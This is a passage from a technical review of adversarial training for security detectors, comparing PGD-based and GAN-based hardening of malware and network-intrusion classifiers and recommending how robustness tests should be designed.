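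The last column shows the asymmetry expected from the two training losses. Under the generator-based attack, the PGD-trained network lost only about 2 points, although it had never trained on a generator's output, while the network trained with its own generator lost about 22.

The results are less one-sided on other images. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Baytaş and Deb's network kept 38.25 percent accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, against 22.87 percent for PGD training. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 46.33 and 41.60 percent. Jiang and colleagues' generator also did better than PGD training on CIFAR-10. Baytaş and Deb's generator also needs less computation, since it produces a change in one pass, while PGD needs a new gradient calculation for every step. Their network did better than PGD training on unaltered images from all three collections, but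 the other two generator-trained networks in the table did worse than PGD training on unaltered images.

Scores like these have often dropped under stronger attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested about 50 published defences with AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a search that uses no gradients. Of 49 networks without a random component, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, PGD training fell only from 47.04 to 44.04 percent. Jang and colleagues' generator-trained network fell from 37.40 to 34.95 percent, so it kept most of its robustness but scored about 9 points below PGD training. On handwritten digits, the two were nearly level at 87.99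 and 88.50 percent.

The retest also casts doubt on some of the figures that Baytaş and Deb used for comparison a year later. They list one gradient-based method at 68.70 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but Croce and Hein had measured 36.45 percent for a network from the same work. Croce and Hein's main results do not include Jiang and colleagues' network, so its apparent lead over PGD training still needs an equally hard test.

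Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks used variations or refinements of PGD training. Some did better than the original method by combining this worst-case training with more data, and one reached 59.53 percent on CIFAR-10.

### When generated samples do help

Training on generated samples is easiest to justify when the defender expects a limited attacker. Tramèr and colleagues support this mathematically by treating each source of adversarial examples as a distribution and applying existing theory on models trained on some distributions and tested on another. If a model does well on the attacks it trained on, its error on a future black-box attack has an upper bound, as long as the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those in training.

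The guarantee is stated for adversarial examples computed on fixed models, but a GAN trained against a fixed detector is a similar source of examples, so the argument should extend to it. That would help explain why Chaitou and colleagues' hardened detector held off most new generators of the same design, and why GADoT worked against altered traffic of the kind it had trained on. An attacker who has the detector's own gradients is likely to be much stronger than the attacks used in training, so the guarantee would not cover that attacker.

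Generated data sometimes helps against gradient attacks too. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained more than 200 neural networks on tables of data, including botnet traffic and phishing addresses. They tested the networks with a gradient attack followed by a genetic search, and counted only altered records that obeyed the dataset's rules. On the phishing data, ordinary training with extra records from CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, could beat worst-case training without extra records.

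That result is an exception, but it may have nothing to do with adversarial samples. CTGAN is trained to imitate the training data, not to evade a detector. The phishing dataset is also the smallest of the five in the benchmark, with 11,430 addresses, so the extra records may have made up for a shortage of examples. On the botnet and phishing data, some kinds of synthetic records made ordinarily trained networks more robust and others made them less robust, although accuracy on unaltered records was similar. No generator was consistently best. When Simonetto and colleagues combined synthetic records with worst-case training, the simplest method, which mixes the features of two real records from the same class, was best most often.

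Average protection may not be enough when the attacker chooses the attack. In a 2017 competition on defending image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network finished first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3 percent accuracy averaged over attacks that could not query it. They then published the network, and other teams built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3 percent, but its accuracy fell to 11.8 percent on some attacks. Another entry, which randomly changed each image before passing it to the published network, kept at least 53.6 percent accuracy on every attack submitted.

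## Training on worst-case perturbations and its limits

Worst-case adversarial training has held up better under strong attacks on image classifiers than most other defences, and researchers have since tried it on detectors for malware and network traffic. It mainly protects a detector against the kind of change used in training, up to the same size.

### The min-max objective

Under Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective, training looks for the parameters θ that keep the average loss lowest when every record carries its most damaging permitted change, δ. Finding that change exactly is usually too slow, so training alternates between attack and defence on each small batch of records:

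1. PGD takes several steps from each record, within the budget, to raise the current detector's loss.
2. The training program calculates the loss on the altered records, using their original labels.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower that loss, treating the altered records as fixed.
4. It discards the altered records, because the adjustment has changed which alterations do the most damage, and moves on to the next batch.

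The third step treats δ as fixed, even though the most damaging δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ truly maximizes the loss, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ is then the gradient of the loss at that δ. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so if the attack in the first step is weak, the detector trains against perturbations that are easier than the worst case.

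The linear detector with 26 features, where an attacker could lower the score by 0.1 through each feature, also shows how this training changes a model. Suppose an attack record scores 2.2, with six strong features contributing 0.3 each and twenty weak ones 0.02 each. The weak features add 0.4 to the score but let an attacker subtract 2.0.

| Features used | Probability of attack, unaltered record | After a worst-case change |
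|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 90% | 40% |
| Six strong ones | 86% | 77% |

Ordinary training keeps the weak features because they help a little on unaltered data, while worst-case training tends to drop them. A more robust detector can therefore be less accurate, because it misses some real attacks that stand out only through many weak features combined.

### The cost in computing time

Each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation, so training with five steps takes roughly six times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found that five-step training took 3.0 to 4.5 times as long as ordinary training, or about an hour at most instead of a quarter of an hour. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) put the increase in training time at 8 to 12 times for Lucas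 and colleagues' 2023 work on detectors that read a program's raw bytes.

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, but the hardened network then runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi seem to overlook this when they estimate that adversarial training would cost $1,334 a day for a million samples. The figure is ten times the daily price of one graphics processor, as if every scan also took ten times as long.

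### Malware detectors and the training budget

Li and colleagues' detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. To handle drift, the gradual change in malware over time, it trains each month on programs from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled programs from the current month, then classifies the next month's programs. During training, a discriminator tries to tell the old programs from the new ones, and the detector learns features that make this hard. This setup resembles a GAN, but it did not make the detector robust. PGD got every attacked program past the unhardened version, even at the smaller of two perturbation budgets, 2/255 of a pixel's range.

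Li and colleagues then hardened the detector in several ways and attacked each version with 20 PGD steps, four times as many as in training. For a fair comparison, they attacked only malware that all nine versions had detected before it was altered. The best versions trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 let through 2 to 5 percent on average when attacked with the same budget. Against attacks at 8/255, with the threshold set for 2 percent false positives, a version trained at 2/255 let through 70 percent, while one trained at 8/255 let through 9 percent.

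The table gives percentages averaged over three thresholds. MalGuise is a black-box attack that alters the working program without changing its behaviour. The two PGD rows are for the versions trained on altered programs from both the old and the new months.

| Training | PGD at 8/255: evasion | MalGuise: evasion | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
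| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise samples from the new month | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise samples from old and new months | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

The detector fails at the larger budget because the training objective directly constrains its behaviour only for changes within the training budget. Nasr and colleagues saw the same failure in Gmail's file-type model, where attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit almost always succeeded.

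Training with a larger perturbation budget also makes the detector miss more unaltered malware. The version trained at 8/255 missed 42 percent of it, compared with 30 percent for the unhardened version. These extra misses would occur even if no one tried to evade the detector.

PGD training also did little against MalGuise. The differences between 10 and 15 percent in that column are smaller than the variation from month to month. PGD changes nearly every pixel slightly, and an equivalent change to a program's bytes would usually break it, while MalGuise changes a few places in the file. MalGuise can work as an attack, since it evaded MalConv more than 90 percent of the time in a check by Li and colleagues. They suggest that their own detector's image network smooths out small local changes. For this detector at least, robustness to unrealistic perturbations did not replace training on realistic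 ones. PGD also still evaded the MalGuise-trained versions every time.

Training on both kinds of sample may work better. El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026), in *Q-MALDetect*, hardened an image-based Linux malware detector that includes a small simulated quantum circuit. In each of five rounds, they replaced half the training programs with fresh PGD versions and added rebuilt programs containing instructions that do nothing. PGD's success rate fell from 52.3 to 5.7 percent, and that of an attack that inserts such instructions fell from 32.9 to 9.0 percent.

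A combined attack that runs FGSM and then PGD from the result still succeeded 34.0 percent of the time, down from 78.7 percent. Each stage gets a fresh budget, so the total change can be twice the size used in training. This is another budget mismatch, so the 34 percent does not show that PGD training fails within its own budget.

El Maouaki and colleagues tested on only 100 held-out malware programs and no held-out benign ones, and they do not report false alarms after hardening. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every program would have a rate of zero.

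Lucas and colleagues' work is often cited as the case where adversarial training worked for malware detectors. According to Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, the training cut the attack success rate from 90 to 5 percent in controlled settings. Li and colleagues also describe this line of work as effective against three earlier attacks that alter a program's bytes.

### Network detectors

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a small neural network, ADV_NN, on UNSW-NB15. They gradually raised the PGD budget to 0.2 and added two loss terms, which keep the network's gradients and its internal representation similar on altered and unaltered records. At a budget of 0.15, ADV_NN was 83.7 percent accurate under PGD, compared with 46.5 percent for an ordinary network. The added terms contributed little, since worst-case training without them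 reached 82.25 percent in the tuning runs.

The PGD attack was weaker than its 0.15 budget implied because it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could not change any feature by more than 0.10. Accuracy was therefore identical at budgets of 0.10 and 0.15. Single-step FGSM, which uses the whole budget, lowered accuracy further, to 80.5 percent.

ADV_NN's false alarms are a bigger problem. On unaltered data, it was 86 percent accurate, compared with 95 percent for a random forest. Its published accuracy, precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about a third of normal records, while the forest flagged roughly 7 percent. Network operators could not use a detector with that many false alarms, however well it resists PGD.

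The study also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of evasion. Under PGD, a transformer network's accuracy fell from 93 to 62 percent, but its detection rate stayed at 92 percent, so the attack would not have helped malicious traffic get through. Accuracy fell because the attack also altered normal records, and the network flagged more of them.

In a paper with the same main title, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ADV_NN as a baseline and tested it on the same dataset at a perturbation budget of 0.3. They define attack success as 100 percent minus accuracy, so it includes false alarms.

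| Network | Unaltered accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| ADV_NN, rebuilt | 94.9% | 73.0% | 71.3% |
| Nasir and colleagues' system | 95.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

Even the best of the three failed on two-thirds of the records. The true worst-case failure rate is probably higher, because PGD again took ten steps of 0.01, far too few for a budget of 0.3, and again harmed both hardened networks less than FGSM did. Heydari and Nyarko's ordinary network seems to have been poorly trained, since it scored 78.6 percent and the ordinary network here scored 94.2 percent, although the two studies split the data differently.

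Nasir and colleagues' system measures how much an attack shifts the output of each hidden layer and adds a penalty for that shift, multiplied by a learned weight for each layer. But training can always reduce the total loss by lowering those weights, and nothing stops them from going below zero. They ended near −19, so the term rewards the shift it was meant to penalise. The system's gain of about 4.5 points over ADV_NN therefore probably comes from something else, such as the extra classifiers attached to its hidden layers.

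In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) had better results with a more realistic attack. Their detector treats hosts as points and traffic flows as lines between them, and the attacker hides by opening extra connections from a compromised machine. For training, they copied benign flows and reassigned them to rarely connected hosts. In the best case, a botnet called Menti, the average detection rate under one such attack rose from 2.7 to 92.6 percent, and average F1 scores on unaltered traffic rose slightly.

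A fixed rule generates the training samples without searching for the most damaging connections, so this is not worst-case training. The test attacks also did not adapt to the hardened detector. Galli and colleagues caution that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that resemble the training samples. Still, their result suggests that a defender who knows how an attacker can change the traffic may not need to give up accuracy.

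### Robustness and unseen attack families

A detector that resists altered versions of known attacks may still miss new kinds of attack. Some researchers assume it will catch them, and use perturbed or GAN-generated records as stand-ins for unseen attacks. Zaro had planned to do the same, adding real unseen attacks only as a check. The stand-ins did not match the real attacks, so Zaro made that the subject of the study.

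For each of six attack families, Zaro retrained the detectors without that family and tested them on it. The table compares the average detection rate on these unseen families with the lowest detection rate under any tested attack at budgets up to 0.2. All rates use a threshold set for 1 percent false positives.

| Detector | Known attacks, perturbed | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
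| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree-based detectors were equally robust, but one caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other. A perturbed flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family can lie anywhere in the feature space. The gap remained in a second dataset. It also remained for the three detectors tested on flows from later in each recording than the training flows. Zaro did not harden any of these detectors, so the experiment does not show whether worst-case training would widen or narrow the gap.

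### Alternatives to worst-case training

Among the alternatives, tree-based detectors have the strongest evidence of robustness, though only against a restricted attacker. Even at a perturbation budget of 0.5, Zaro's exact solver certified at least 98.8 percent of the tested flows for the random forest and 99.3 percent for XGBoost, neither of which was adversarially trained. Zaro suspects, but did not test, that the trees rely on features the attacker could not change, such as the victim's replies.

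Heydari and Nyarko's random forest did much worse. Its accuracy fell to 49.8 percent on PGD samples, which must have been generated using another model. Their attack could apparently change all 42 features, including the numeric codes for categories such as protocol. A proof of robustness therefore depends on an accurate list of the features that an attacker can change.

Cleaning the input before classification has a mixed record. El Maouaki and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of their detector to remove small perturbations, and PGD's success rate fell from 52.3 to 27.3 percent. But the success rate of the attack that inserts do-nothing instructions rose from 32.9 to 39.7 percent. With the autoencoder in place, the detector gave more weight to the code section of the file, which this attack changes.

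Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's defence rounds a program's features more coarsely when the detector is unsure, and consults a second set of features. On a large set of Windows programs, attacks succeeded 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent under adversarial training. The defence caught slightly more unaltered malware, 93.0 percent versus 91.8 percent. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi credit its strong results against the Carlini-Wagner attack to disrupted gradients, which is worrying because gradient masking often fails against a better attack. They passed gradients through the rounding step and tested a stronger version of PGD, but a search that uses only the detector's score would be a more convincing test.

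Commercial products combine several detectors. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built one with three layers: signatures, a decision-tree model that examines the file, and a neural network that examines the program's behaviour in an emulator. They tested 37 configurations against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

The most robust configuration sent every program that the first two layers did not flag to the emulator. It was also the slowest, averaging at least four seconds per program, about ten times as long as the others. Faster configurations let the tree model clear programs that it was confident were benign, so an attacker who fooled that model evaded the whole system. One of them still caught about 96 percent of unaltered malware at roughly 1 percent false positives, which shows that a detector can have this weakness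 and still do well on ordinary tests.

Signatures stopped about 75 percent of the attacks on the most robust configuration when the attacker did not know them, and about 25 percent when the attacker did. Much of the system's protection therefore depended on keeping the signatures secret. Ponte and colleagues attacked the early layers and passed the results to the full system, because querying all three layers thousands of times would have taken too long. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on robustness. They did not attack the behaviour model directly.

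Li and colleagues propose running a PGD-trained detector and a MalGuise-trained one side by side and flagging anything that either flags. An attacker would have to fool both at once. They have not tested the idea, and the false positive rate could be as high as the two detectors' rates added together.

### What a sound test must include

A test of a hardened detector needs to compare it with one of the same design, trained on the same real data without the hardening. The NAttack experiment lacked such a baseline.

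Researchers should alter only malicious samples in the attack and report the detection rate at a threshold set on separate benign data. They should choose the threshold to give a false positive rate that an operator could accept, and report detection of unaltered attacks at the same threshold. ADV_NN's 83.7 percent accuracy under attack looks much less impressive given its false alarms.

The attacker should have the finished detector's parameters and enough steps to use the whole budget. The number of steps multiplied by the step size should comfortably exceed the budget, which it does not in either network study. Researchers should then add steps and random starting points until the success rate stops rising. Next, they should run a search that uses only the detector's scores, since it can find evasive inputs that gradient attacks miss when gradients are masked. For tree-based detectors,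 they should use that search or an exact solver instead of PGD.

The test should include perturbation budgets well above the one used in training, up to a size where the attack almost always succeeds, and express them in the original units, such as bytes or seconds. It should also include a different kind of change from the one used in training. For example, a detector trained on small changes to every feature should be tested with large changes to a few features, and vice versa. For a detector trained on a GAN's output, researchers should train many new generators against the finished detector and report the highest success rate as well as the average.

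At least one attack should produce working programs or real traffic. Where that is impossible, researchers should recalculate interdependent features after every change, though this may not alter the result. In Zaro's tests, between 74 and 93 percent of perturbed flows broke a rule such as bytes per second equalling bytes divided by duration, but enforcing the rules made no significant difference to detection under the strongest score-based attack. If the detector is one layer of a larger product, researchers should also test the whole product, since other layers may stop the attack or let it bypass the hardened part.

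Researchers should test on later data and on attack families absent from training, and report those results separately from robustness. They should also repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, since Zaro's transformer caught 88 percent of an unseen botnet's flows in one run and none in the other four.
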